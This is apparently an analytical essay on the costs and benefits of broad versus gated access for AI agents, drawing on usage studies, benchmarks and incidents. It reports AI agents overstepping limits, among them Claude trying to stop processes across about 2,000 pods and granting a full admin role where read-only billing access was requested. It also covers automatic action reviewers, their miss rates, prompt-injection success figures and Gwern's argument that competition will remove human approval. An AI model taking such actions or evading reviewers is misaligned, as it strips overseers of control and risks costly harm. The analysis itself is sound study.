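If the customer's message had contained a hidden instruction to refund $2,400 to another account, the software would have rejected the amount, and the agent would have had nowhere to enter the account. But the software wouldn't detect that a photo showed someone else's broken bench. A dishonest customer might get $200 that way without an employee checking the claim, though the daily limit would stop a gang from repeating the trick thousands of times.

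In the earlier example, 100 refunds had a net value of $350 with broad access and $100 with text-only access. Suppose that with gated access, ten of the 100 refunds need approval, and each approval costs as much as entering a refund by hand, for a total of $25. If checking costs $20 and expected losses are $15, the net value is $340, which is 97% of the value with broad access.

This leaves out the cost of building the tool. If that cost were $20,000, the extra $240 per batch compared with text-only access would repay it after 84 batches. A shop that issues 100 refunds a day would recover its money in three months, but one that issues 100 a year would do better to keep entering them by hand.

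### A million tool calls

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. Nearly 50% were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

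At that rate, a company that required approval for every irreversible action would interrupt its agents about once every 125 calls. But the rate depends on the work. An agent that looks up four records and then emails a customer takes an irreversible action in one of its five calls.

The study also counts calls without weighting them by value, so 200 file edits count 200 times as much as one large payment. The 0.8% of calls that are irreversible could therefore account for much of the value agents produce and much of the harm they could do.

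Anthropic's researchers checked some of Claude's labels by hand and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figure is probably below 73%. But customers may review an agent's work in systems that Anthropic can't see. Claude also couldn't always tell real actions from tests, so some of the cryptocurrency trades in the sample may have been simulated. All the data came from one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have improved since then.

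People supervised complex work less closely. They appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many, and that experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may also set harder tasks.

The same study examined why Claude Code stops to consult its user. Missing credentials or access accounted for 12% of stops and requests for approval for 11%, while 35% offered a choice between approaches. Another 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, some of which Claude Code might have obtained itself with broader access. In coding, broader access and fewer approvals would probably prevent between about a quarter and just under half of these stops. Most of the others were about what the user wanted.

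### Customer-service agents with fixed tools

In tau-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, a second model plays the customer, and the agent has to resolve the request while following a written company policy. *CAST* (2026) describes a retail version with 15 tools, seven of which change records, and an airline version with 13 tools, six of which change records. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), the agent passes in the newer tau2-bench only if the database ends up exactly as it should. *PolicyGuide* (2026) adds that some tasks require the agent to refuse requests that the policy forbids.

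The telecom tasks include steps that only the customer can take, such as changing something on their own phone. The agent has to explain what to do and wait, and broader access to the company's systems wouldn't change that.

A company may need an agent to do the same job thousands of times, so a single success is weak evidence that the agent is reliable enough. Researchers therefore often report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, and one that succeeds 99% of the time has a 92% chance.

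Published scores warrant caution because the test has had many errors. The latest release of tau2-bench contains more than 75 fixes to its retail and airline tasks; the original test had 165 such tasks. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, reports that some tasks in the English test are still impossible or have no single right outcome, and that the English test's method of combining scores overstates some models' performance. The scores are therefore better for comparing agents on the same release than for estimating how many real customers an agent could serve.

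*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists typical failures in this kind of work: giving wrong information, breaking policy, leaving transactions unfinished and misunderstanding the customer. A gate can prevent some policy violations, such as an excessive refund, but neither a gate nor broad access can prevent the agent from telling a customer the wrong delivery date.

### Operating a computer like an employee

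If a company's software has no suitable tools, an agent can look at the screen and use the mouse and keyboard. This usually gives the agent broad access, because it works through an employee's login and can click on anything the employee can.

Agents have become very good at short tasks of this kind. When OSWorld, a test with 369 desktop tasks, was released in 2024, the best model completed 12% of them and people completed 72%. By July 2026, leading agents had passed 85% on a revised version, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). But the typical task takes a person only about two minutes.

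*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) contains 108 tasks that typically take a person about 1.6 hours each. In one, the agent has to claim back an expense through an old web portal. It must follow a PDF guide, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and recover missing employee details from an earlier report. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

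Each task has about 27 checkpoints. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, but a task counts as finished only if all of them are passed. The table combines results from the original paper with later ones that the developers reported and Steel.dev collected.

| System | Partial score | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% |
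| Claude Fable 5.1, on modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |

GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on this test also includes partial credit, so the model probably completed far fewer than 72.6% of the tasks. Partial completion is a bigger problem for actions than for documents. A market report missing a quarter of its content is still usable, but an expense claim for the wrong amount may be worse than no claim, because an employee has to find and withdraw it.

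Simular reports a cost of $15.70 per task. At its success rate, that comes to about $56 per finished task, excluding the cost of checking which tasks the agent finished.

The researchers found that Claude Opus 4.8 and its contemporaries could click and code well enough, but failed because they lost track of requirements, missed new information, guessed when they should have requested clarification, or didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

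Agents also fail many long tasks in other tests. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, May 2026) tested agents on 106 long tasks in 23 business web applications, and the best models finished fewer than 4%. More recently, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 47.5% of tasks on version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 46.9%, according to Snorkel AI. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes that test as having over 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields and letting agents use both the screen and a command line.

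As with design work, restricting agents to narrow interfaces gives up less economic value now than it would if agents were more capable, because even those with full use of a computer finish fewer than half of their long tasks. This could change quickly as models improve.

### Named tools or the screen

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the two ways of operating software on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. Some agents could use only the screen and others only a set of commands, but the goals, starting conditions and final checks were identical. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command agent 48.2%. Much of the gap arose because the commands didn't cover everything the tasks needed. After the researchers used the test's checks to find and add missing commands, the command agent's score rose to 69.3%.

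A company wouldn't have those checks to guide it, so 69.3% may be optimistic. But it would have records of customer requests. If ten tools cover 95 of every 100 requests, employees can handle the other five, and the company doesn't have to give the agent a general login.

*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) changed only the interface, keeping the model and the available operations the same. The four tasks involved navigating buildings and picking out objects in 3D scans and videos. Scores differed by at most four points, and each interface scored higher on two tasks. These tasks have little in common with issuing refunds, but the result suggests that a good model loses little accuracy when restricted to named operations, provided they include the ones it needs.

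Named tools can also be much cheaper. Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* describes a small test on an administration panel, in which an agent using the screen needed 53 steps and 551,000 tokens, while one using structured tools needed eight calls and 12,000 tokens. Reflex has an interest in this result because it offers software that generates such tools.

Giving agents both named tools and screen control helps, but they don't always choose well between them. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that adding the tools to screen control improved accuracy and reduced the number of steps for most models. However, *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) points out that even strong models used the tools on only 36.3% of tasks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends named tools where they are adequate and the screen where they aren't, with the same policies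 and records for both.

### Approving fewer actions

An approval step is useful only if the person reads what they are approving. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Most of the individual requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

In an experiment, a research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with Claude Code and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. A separate model that checks each action before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands.

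Companies have found two main ways to have agents ask for approval less often. One is to run the agent in a sandbox, where it can work freely with the files and has to ask only when it needs something outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. However, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

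The other way is to let the automatic reviewer decide. Claude Code has done this by default on most of its plans since August 2026. Fixed rules apply before the reviewer does, so an operator can still forbid an action or insist on approving it. When the reviewer blocks something, Claude can look for a safer method or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand.

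The code editor Cursor has a similar reviewer. Most actions never reach it because an allowlist or sandbox already covers them. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

Anthropic says that business users who adopted automatic review submit about 25% more pull requests. Keen users may have been more likely to adopt it, which would exaggerate the effect. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. A model graded these sessions, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

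Two incidents inside Anthropic show the kinds of mistakes a reviewer can catch in system administration. In one, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and delete others, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. A named tool that could grant only billing access would have prevented the second mistake without a reviewer.

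Automatic review also helps against prompt injection. In tests that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic, attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's automatic review. No attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer. But attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it, so most of the protection came from the models' own resistance.

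Anthropic's automatic reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment and 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to defeat it. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automatic review for all coding but goes back to approving each step when the work affects other teams.

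### What broad access can cost

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, partly by using one of the exchange's own AI tools. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's report:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. |
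| September | A fake recruiter approached another engineer, who later downloaded a coding test containing malware. |
| 20 October | The attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. |
| 29 October | They used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes, they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP, and then they moved on to others. |

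By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen money was frozen or intercepted.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new part of the attack was its use of the victim's own AI. He said none of the other elements required an AI model: a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software.

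If Segal is right, tighter restrictions on the AI tool would have closed one route, but the attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and might have found another. They could also exploit the broad deployment permission without any AI. Limiting how much the transfer service could pay out without a second approval might have reduced the loss, whether a person, a script or an AI made the request, as long as the attackers couldn't change the limit. But exchange customers often move large sums, so a low limit would delay many honest withdrawals.

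The theft also shows the risk of letting an agent act within seconds. That speed is valuable when a server crashes or a price moves, but anyone who hijacks the agent can act just as fast. Four minutes is too little time for most companies to notice a theft, find the right person and stop it.

Whether broad access is worth this risk depends on how much a hijacked system could lose. Suppose broad access earns a company $100,000 a year more than gated access but makes a $20 million theft possible. Broad access is then worse on average if the yearly chance of that theft is above 0.5%, and few companies can estimate such a small probability with any confidence. An agent that books restaurants with a $200 prepaid card can spend at most $200, so its user has little reason to require approval for each booking.

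## What it costs when people carry out the steps

A single hand-off to a person costs little, but a job with dozens of them may cost more than the AI saves. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, describe this trade-off with a formula for the total cost of a task:

*C* = *f* + *m* · *s*

The task has *s* steps, such as a search, a calculation or a command. The user puts in a fixed effort *f* once per task and an effort *m* for every step. In chat, *f* is low because the user only has to type a question, but *m* is high because the user has to read each answer, decide what to do next and do it. With an agent, *f* is higher because the user has to describe the whole job in advance and check the result, but *m* is lower because the agent carries out the steps itself.

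The agent is the cheaper choice when

*f*(agent) + *m*(agent) · *s* < *f*(chat) + *m*(chat) · *s*

Solving for *s* gives the break-even number of steps:

*s*\* = (*f*(agent) − *f*(chat)) ÷ (*m*(chat) − *m*(agent))

If a task takes one minute plus five minutes per step with chat, and ten minutes plus half a minute per step with an agent, the two take the same time at (10 − 1) ÷ (5 − 0.5) = 2 steps.

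| Steps in the task (invented costs) | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| 2 | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 5 | 26 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| 20 | 101 minutes | 20 minutes |

The same arithmetic applies to a restricted agent that does most of the steps but leaves some to a person. In the 20-step task, each step left to a person takes five minutes instead of half a minute. If the agent leaves two steps, the task takes 29 minutes, which saves 72 of the 81 minutes that an unrestricted agent would save. If it leaves ten, the task takes 65 minutes, which saves less than half as much time as an unrestricted agent would.

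The extra time also stops people from attempting some tasks. Someone with an hour to spare can't do the 20-step task by chat, but can do it with an agent that leaves them only two steps. A study that times only completed tasks will miss this loss.

The formula leaves out failure because Yang and colleagues assume that either method will complete the task. That is often false for long tasks, as the tests of computer use showed. They also assume that a task is worth nothing until every step is complete, which suits a refund better than a market report, since a partly finished report can still be useful.

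### Perplexity's Search and Computer

Yang and colleagues apply the model to two products from Perplexity. Search looks things up and writes an answer with citations. Computer is an agent that can also run code, create files, operate a browser and use outside services. Some users typed nearly identical opening requests into both products between late February and late May 2026. The researchers sampled 10,000 such pairs of sessions from 8,357 users.

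| Per session | Search | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine work, average | 33 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Machine work, median | 14 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Requests from the user, average | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Estimated time to finish the task, including the person's work | 269 minutes | 36 minutes |

The 87% saving implied by the last row is an estimate, because nobody timed a person doing these tasks. The researchers looked at what Computer had done in each session and assigned a number of minutes to each action that a Search user would have had to do by hand. They assumed five minutes for a terminal command, ten for editing a file and 15 for writing a new one. The assigned times add up to an average of 269 minutes. The 36 minutes for Computer consist of 26 minutes of machine work and an assumed ten minutes for the user to write the request and review the output.

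This method assumes that a person would follow the same procedure as the agent. But an agent might run 20 short commands to inspect a spreadsheet that a person could look over in two minutes, and the method would put the person's time at 100 minutes. As a check, the researchers showed a language model only the user's request and asked how long a skilled professional with Search would need. Its estimates averaged 227 minutes. This check makes a gross error less likely, but it is still a model's estimate of work that nobody did.

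Ten minutes also seems short for writing the request and reviewing the output. Experts needed 109 minutes to review a typical GDPval deliverable, though those tasks were longer. People using Computer sent more than five requests per session and, at the median, typed 46% more text than they did in Search. Yang and colleagues calculate that Computer would still save time if their estimates of manual work were up to seven times too high, or if oversight took up to 24 times as long as they assumed. But they change only one assumption at a time. If manual work took half as long as they estimate and oversight took an hour, the saving would fall from 87% to 36%.

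The choice of sessions probably also favours Computer. The researchers kept only Computer sessions in which the agent took some action beyond research. A customer who typed the same request into Search may have wanted only an answer, but the comparison counts the cost of producing all the agent's files as part of that customer's cost.

To assess quality, the study used a model to check users' next messages for signs that they were unhappy with the last response. The model detected clear dissatisfaction with 1.3% of Computer's responses and 2.9% of Search's. This method misses errors that users don't notice, such as a wrong number.

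Perplexity supplied the data and sells both products, and one of the study's two contact authors has a Perplexity email address. The users were early adopters, many of them paying subscribers, so others may benefit less. The researchers interviewed 25 users, and those who could give figures reported a median speedup of about 25 times, compared with the study's estimate of about seven.

Even if the estimates were exact, they wouldn't measure the value of access alone. Computer has more access than Search, but it also chooses its own steps and works about 48 times as long on each task. A version of Search that worked for 26 minutes and returned a finished draft would close part of the gap without any new permissions.

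The researchers also report that each additional step widens the estimated time gap by 2.4 minutes, as the model predicts. The method partly guarantees this result, because every action the agent takes adds minutes to the person's estimated time. The relationship also holds with the language model's estimates, which is better evidence.

### What a sandbox with search could have saved

If Computer had been able only to search the web and use an isolated computer, it could still have written and edited files and run code, which have the highest charges per action in the study's estimates. But it would have lost its connectors, which link it to services such as a customer's email or cloud storage.

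Only 7.9% of the Computer sessions used a connector. All sessions together averaged 1.19 connector calls each, and the study assumes that a person needs five minutes to replace each call. If people had made all these calls by hand, the average task would have taken about six minutes longer, or 42 minutes instead of 36. On these figures, losing the connectors would reduce the estimated saving by less than 3%.

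The time lost varies widely around the average. Sessions that used a connector made about 15 calls each, which would take a person 75 minutes by hand. In finance, 23% of sessions used a connector. Someone who needs an agent to collect figures from several company accounts would therefore lose a lot of time, while most users would lose none. Some of these calls only fetch information, so a read-only connection would be enough for them.

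Computer could also click through web applications and put websites online, which a closed sandbox would prevent. Yang and colleagues don't say how many of the 269 minutes these actions account for. If each task needed three browser jobs at the study's rate of ten minutes each, doing them by hand would raise the total from 42 to 72 minutes. About 85% of the estimated saving would remain.

The tasks people gave Computer also suggest that much of the work was done inside the sandbox. In a separate sample of 5,000 users, 23% of Computer requests involved at least one task that never appeared among the same users' Search requests. These tasks were mostly developing software and websites, writing manuals and training materials, or drawing charts and diagrams. An agent can do nearly all of this on an isolated computer, although someone has to publish the website.

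A sandbox with search could therefore probably have saved most of whatever time Computer saved. But Computer stopped to ask for approval in about a quarter of its sessions, so it was not an example of broad access with few checks.

### Thirteen rounds or one prompt

In its June 2026 data, Anthropic found a similar contrast for writing a blog post or article, a task that needs little access. When people produce one in Claude's chat or Cowork, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while in Claude Code the median session has a single human prompt.

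A text-only model can write a blog post if the user supplies the facts, so missing tools can't explain all 13 rounds. Cowork can also work with files, so the comparison doesn't separate text-only access from sandbox access. The people using Claude Code may be more willing to delegate. Others may enjoy shaping a post sentence by sentence, in which case their 13 rounds are part of the writing rather than extra work caused by the interface. Anthropic didn't compare the quality of the posts.

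Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Across all kinds of output, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations. About two thirds of this gap arose because people delegated more to Claude Code on the same kinds of task, and the rest because they used the products for different things. Claude Code also runs on stronger models more often, with Opus serving 54% of its sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But when only Sonnet sessions were compared, a gap of 0.26 points remained.

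Some of the time people spend in chat windows is therefore due to the model's low autonomy, and they could reduce that time without granting the model any access. A user can give a text-only model the notes, the audience, the length and two earlier posts, and ask for a finished draft. This takes more time up front but removes most of the steps.

### Where the hand-off falls

A hand-off can cost more than the minutes it takes, because it also affects how much work a person has to check. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a fixed sequence of steps. When an AI does several in a row, a person checks only the output of the last one. If the check fails, the AI tries the whole run again. The expected time is therefore

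time to check the last step ÷ (chance that every step in the run succeeds)

Their example has three steps. Here it is in minutes, with an invented job for the furniture maker's consultant:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check the AI's attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the order file | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Classify unusual orders | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Build the forecast table | 8 | 4 | 90% |

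If each step is considered separately, the first two are quicker by hand and the third is quicker with AI, at 4 ÷ 0.9 = 4.4 minutes, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three in a row, the expected time is only 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. About three attempts in four fail, but checking each one takes only four minutes.

Suppose a restriction forces the consultant to classify the unusual orders, perhaps because the AI can't access the file containing the customers' explanations. This interrupts the AI's run in the middle and brings the total back to 35.4 minutes, adding nearly 20 minutes even though the step takes only six by hand. If the restriction applied to the last step instead, the AI could still do the first two together. The total would then be only 20.3 minutes, even though the last step takes longer by hand than the middle one.

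This suggests that restrictions are least disruptive when the human step comes at the end, as it usually does with sending a report, merging a code change or approving a payment. A missing document or uninstalled package tends to interrupt the work partway through, which is another reason to stock a sandbox in advance. When the order of the work is flexible, the person can also combine several hand-offs, for example by exporting all the sales records at the start instead of one set at a time.

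The example makes long runs look better than they are, because in it the check always catches a failure and takes no longer when it covers more work. In reality, the consultant could easily spend four minutes checking a neat forecast table without noticing that the AI had misclassified half the unusual orders. The AI may also repeat the same mistake on every attempt, in which case trying again won't help.

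Demirer, Horton and colleagues find some support for the model in records of how people use Claude. AI is more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring steps, and people use AI less in workflows where the steps suited to it are scattered. For many occupations, the researchers had to use a language model to put the tasks in order, but the same patterns appeared in business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

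### The weakest remaining step

Once AI has taken over most steps, the remaining ones may determine how much the whole process produces. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, traces this idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When production depends on several essential activities, doing one badly lowers the value of the others. In the strictest version, a firm that can write 100 software features a month but review only 20 will ship 20, even if it learns to write them faster.

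Whether broader access helps then depends on which step is slowest. Suppose the furniture maker needs 200 new product descriptions for its website. A text-only model writes them in ten minutes, a manager reads them at a minute each, and an employee pastes them into the website at two minutes each, for a total of 610 minutes. A model that writes twice as fast would save five minutes, but a tool that lets the AI upload approved descriptions would save 400. The manager's reading would then take up nearly all the remaining time, and giving the AI access to more systems would not shorten it.

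People can also use the time saved to do their remaining work better. Gans suggests that a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can devote more care to strategy. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) conclude in *O-Ring Automation* that automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the others, so an occupation's average exposure to automation is a poor guide to what will happen to that occupation.

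Software offers the best data on how much a gain in one step increases output of the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with others who had been similarly active a year earlier. They measured coding activity mainly by counting commits, which are saved sets of related changes.

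The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that edit files and run code while the developer watches brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But with all these tools, the number of projects developers worked on rose by only about 50%, and the number of releases (versions packaged for others to use) by about 30%.

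The next table shows the separate effects of the first two generations at each stage, about six months after adoption.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

To explain the decline, Demirer, Musolff and Yang assume that each stage combines the output of the previous one with further work, such as review. They fit a formula to the autocomplete results. If a stage receives *A* times as much material as before and everything else stays the same, its output grows by a factor of

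(0.75 · *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 54% more files, close to the observed 51%. As *A* grows, the first term approaches zero and the factor approaches 1.59, so even unlimited code would produce at most 59% more files. Applying the formula stage by stage gives about 9% more releases, whether developers write three times as much code or an unlimited amount.

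Interactive agents exceed this limit for files because they help with more than one stage of the work. Besides writing code, they can run tests and make changes across a whole project. A sandbox gives them enough access to do this. The study doesn't isolate the effect of this extra access, though, because models also improved between generations. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after a stronger model, Opus 4.5, became available, even though the tool was the same.

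The agents that work alone could not publish releases, so the study reports no separate effect on releases for them. Letting them publish would probably have made little difference in most cases, because testing a program and deciding whether it is ready usually take far longer than publishing it. An agent can help with testing, but someone still has to decide what the software should do and whether it does it well enough.

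The study has several weaknesses. Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. To test for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but adopting Docker, which packages software to run on different machines, was followed by a 23% increase. The study's average percentages also weight all developers equally, however much code they write. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers but by 62% in the most active quarter, so total output grew less than the average percentages. Counting releases treats a small correction the same as a major new version, so it could miss growth in what each release contains.

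Releasing more software doesn't necessarily mean that people use more of it. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the boom to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on Apple's store, Google's store or the Chrome store for browser extensions. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether users just haven't found them. An AI with access to a developer's advertising account might help an app get noticed, but it can't give customers more time to use apps.

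Other bottlenecks are in the organisations an agent has to deal with. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, points out that a worker can start using a chatbot without changing anything else in the company. An agent that negotiates purchases needs information from colleagues, some of whom may have reasons to withhold it, and suppliers who are willing to deal with it. For this reason, Bryan expects the benefits of agents to lag behind their technical ability, perhaps by many years. For example, a furniture maker's agent and a supplier's agent might agree on a 20,000-page supply contract that covers every contingency. The furniture maker could let its agent sign, but the supplier may still insist on a signature from a person who has read the contract.

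## Whether restricted AI would lose to unrestricted AI

A firm that has people approve and carry out its AI's actions can profit from the AI and still lose its customers to a rival that lets its AI act directly. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, predicts that this will usually happen. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, written years before ChatGPT, argues against a proposal to make AI safe by limiting it to calculating and advising, while people approve and carry out every action. Gwern calls an AI limited in this way a tool AI, and one that takes actions itself an agent AI. A tool AI has roughly text-only access, but it also leaves every decision to a person, so the essay is about both access and autonomy.

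### Waiting for a person

Gwern argues on economic grounds that people want results, and that advice is only a substitute. With a navigation app, for example, "we want to be at our destination without doing any driving". Customers will therefore prefer an AI that finishes the job, unless it is considerably worse than one that only gives advice.

The person also limits speed. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, a computer engineering rule about the same kind of bottleneck that slows software releases. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. The table applies the law to an invented job that takes a person five minutes to approve.

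| AI's time | Total time with approval | Speedup from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|
| 95 minutes | 100 minutes | 1.05 times |
| 45 minutes | 50 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 6 minutes | 6 times |

The faster and cheaper the AI gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person who approves its work. Suppose a customer would pay $100 for a job, the AI costs $1 to run, and the five minutes an employee spends approving the work cost $5. A firm that requires approval nets $94 and one that doesn't nets $99, so retained value is about 95%. But if the second firm cuts its price to $3, the first can't match it without losing money. High retained value therefore doesn't guarantee survival in a market where competition pushes prices down to costs.

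Risk can reverse this. If one job in 100 contains a mistake that costs $1,000, skipping approval adds $10 to the expected cost of each job. The firm that requires approval then has lower costs, as long as its employees catch more than half the mistakes. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of hacking may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

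Gwern's best example is high-frequency trading, where no profitable firm could put many people in the loop. When something goes wrong, losses can mount before anyone understands the problem. A program can check a trade against a loss limit far faster than a person can read the trade. This speed rules out human approval of each trade, but it is compatible with gated access.

The essay's chess example also concerns autonomy more than access. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games. The person had become a liability, but letting the program play alone required no new access, because a chess program only has to receive a position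 and return a move.

### Choosing what to compute and learn

Gwern also argues that being able to act makes a system better at answering questions. The essay's "trivial proof" is that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent can do as well as a tool by only answering questions, and can do better whenever some other action would help.

As Gwern notes, the proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. Real systems sometimes haven't. For example, GPT-5 scored 6.8 points lower on biomedical questions when it had a computer to use. The proof also covers only how well the system performs, not any harm the extra actions could do.

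Gwern's "actions" include sending emails and making payments, but most of the essay concerns choices that a system makes while it computes an answer or learns. The table sorts the main kinds of action by the least access each needs.

| Action | How it helps | Lowest sufficient level |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on some parts of the input | Less computation goes to irrelevant parts | Text-only |
| Compute for longer on hard questions | Easy questions stay cheap | Text-only |
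| Ask users whether an answer helped | The system learns which answers are useful | Text-only |
| Store and look up intermediate results | The system can handle larger problems | Text-only for short notes, sandbox for files |
| Choose which stored examples to train on | Training skips what the system already knows | Sandbox |
| Test new designs for AI models | A search may find better designs than engineers do by hand | Sandbox |
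| Practise in a game or simulation | The system finds strategies that no human example contains | Sandbox |
| Look for new examples on the web | They fill gaps in the training data | Read-only |
| Experiment on customers, markets or machines | The results reveal facts nobody has recorded | Gated, unless a person carries out the experiment |

Only the last row requires power over outside systems. Today's language models already do the first two with text-only access. Their basic design lets them weigh some words more heavily than others, and many reason at length before answering a hard question.

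The Go program AlphaGo shows how much a system can learn in a closed environment. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which required only a simulated board. More recently, a team of AI agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the proof checker Lean accepts. According to an account relayed by Putera, the agents took just under two weeks and produced about six billion tokens. Lean can run on an isolated computer, where an agent can use it to check whether each step is valid. But the furniture maker has no equally reliable simulation of its customers, so it can learn some of what it wants to know only from the market.

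Even then, the AI can choose an experiment without carrying it out. Suppose an engineer wants to find the load at which a bracket bends, to within one kilogram, and it could be anything up to 1,000 kilograms. Testing loads picked at random in advance would take roughly 1,000 tests. An AI that sees each result before choosing the next load can halve the remaining range every time, starting with 500 kilograms, then trying 250 if the bracket bends or 750 if it doesn't. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. More generally, if *ε* is the acceptable error as a share of the whole range, the number of tests falls from about 1/*ε* to about log(1/*ε*).

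Gwern cites savings of this kind as a benefit of agency. But a text-only model can get the full saving with ten hand-offs, naming each load and waiting for the engineer to report what happened. Hand-offs become impractical when the AI needs thousands of results, for instance to learn which of many web page designs sells the most benches. A tool that lets the AI switch between approved designs would then be more useful.

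A company can also restrict a system after training without losing everything the system learned by acting. The small model that Cheng and colleagues trained in a sandbox improved even on tests where it had no sandbox. Gwern's argument about intelligence is therefore a good reason to let AI systems act during training, but a much weaker reason to give them passwords after deployment.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

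The proposal Gwern attacks comes largely from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument, which was part of a 2012 critique of an institute that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. In general, a tool works in two steps:

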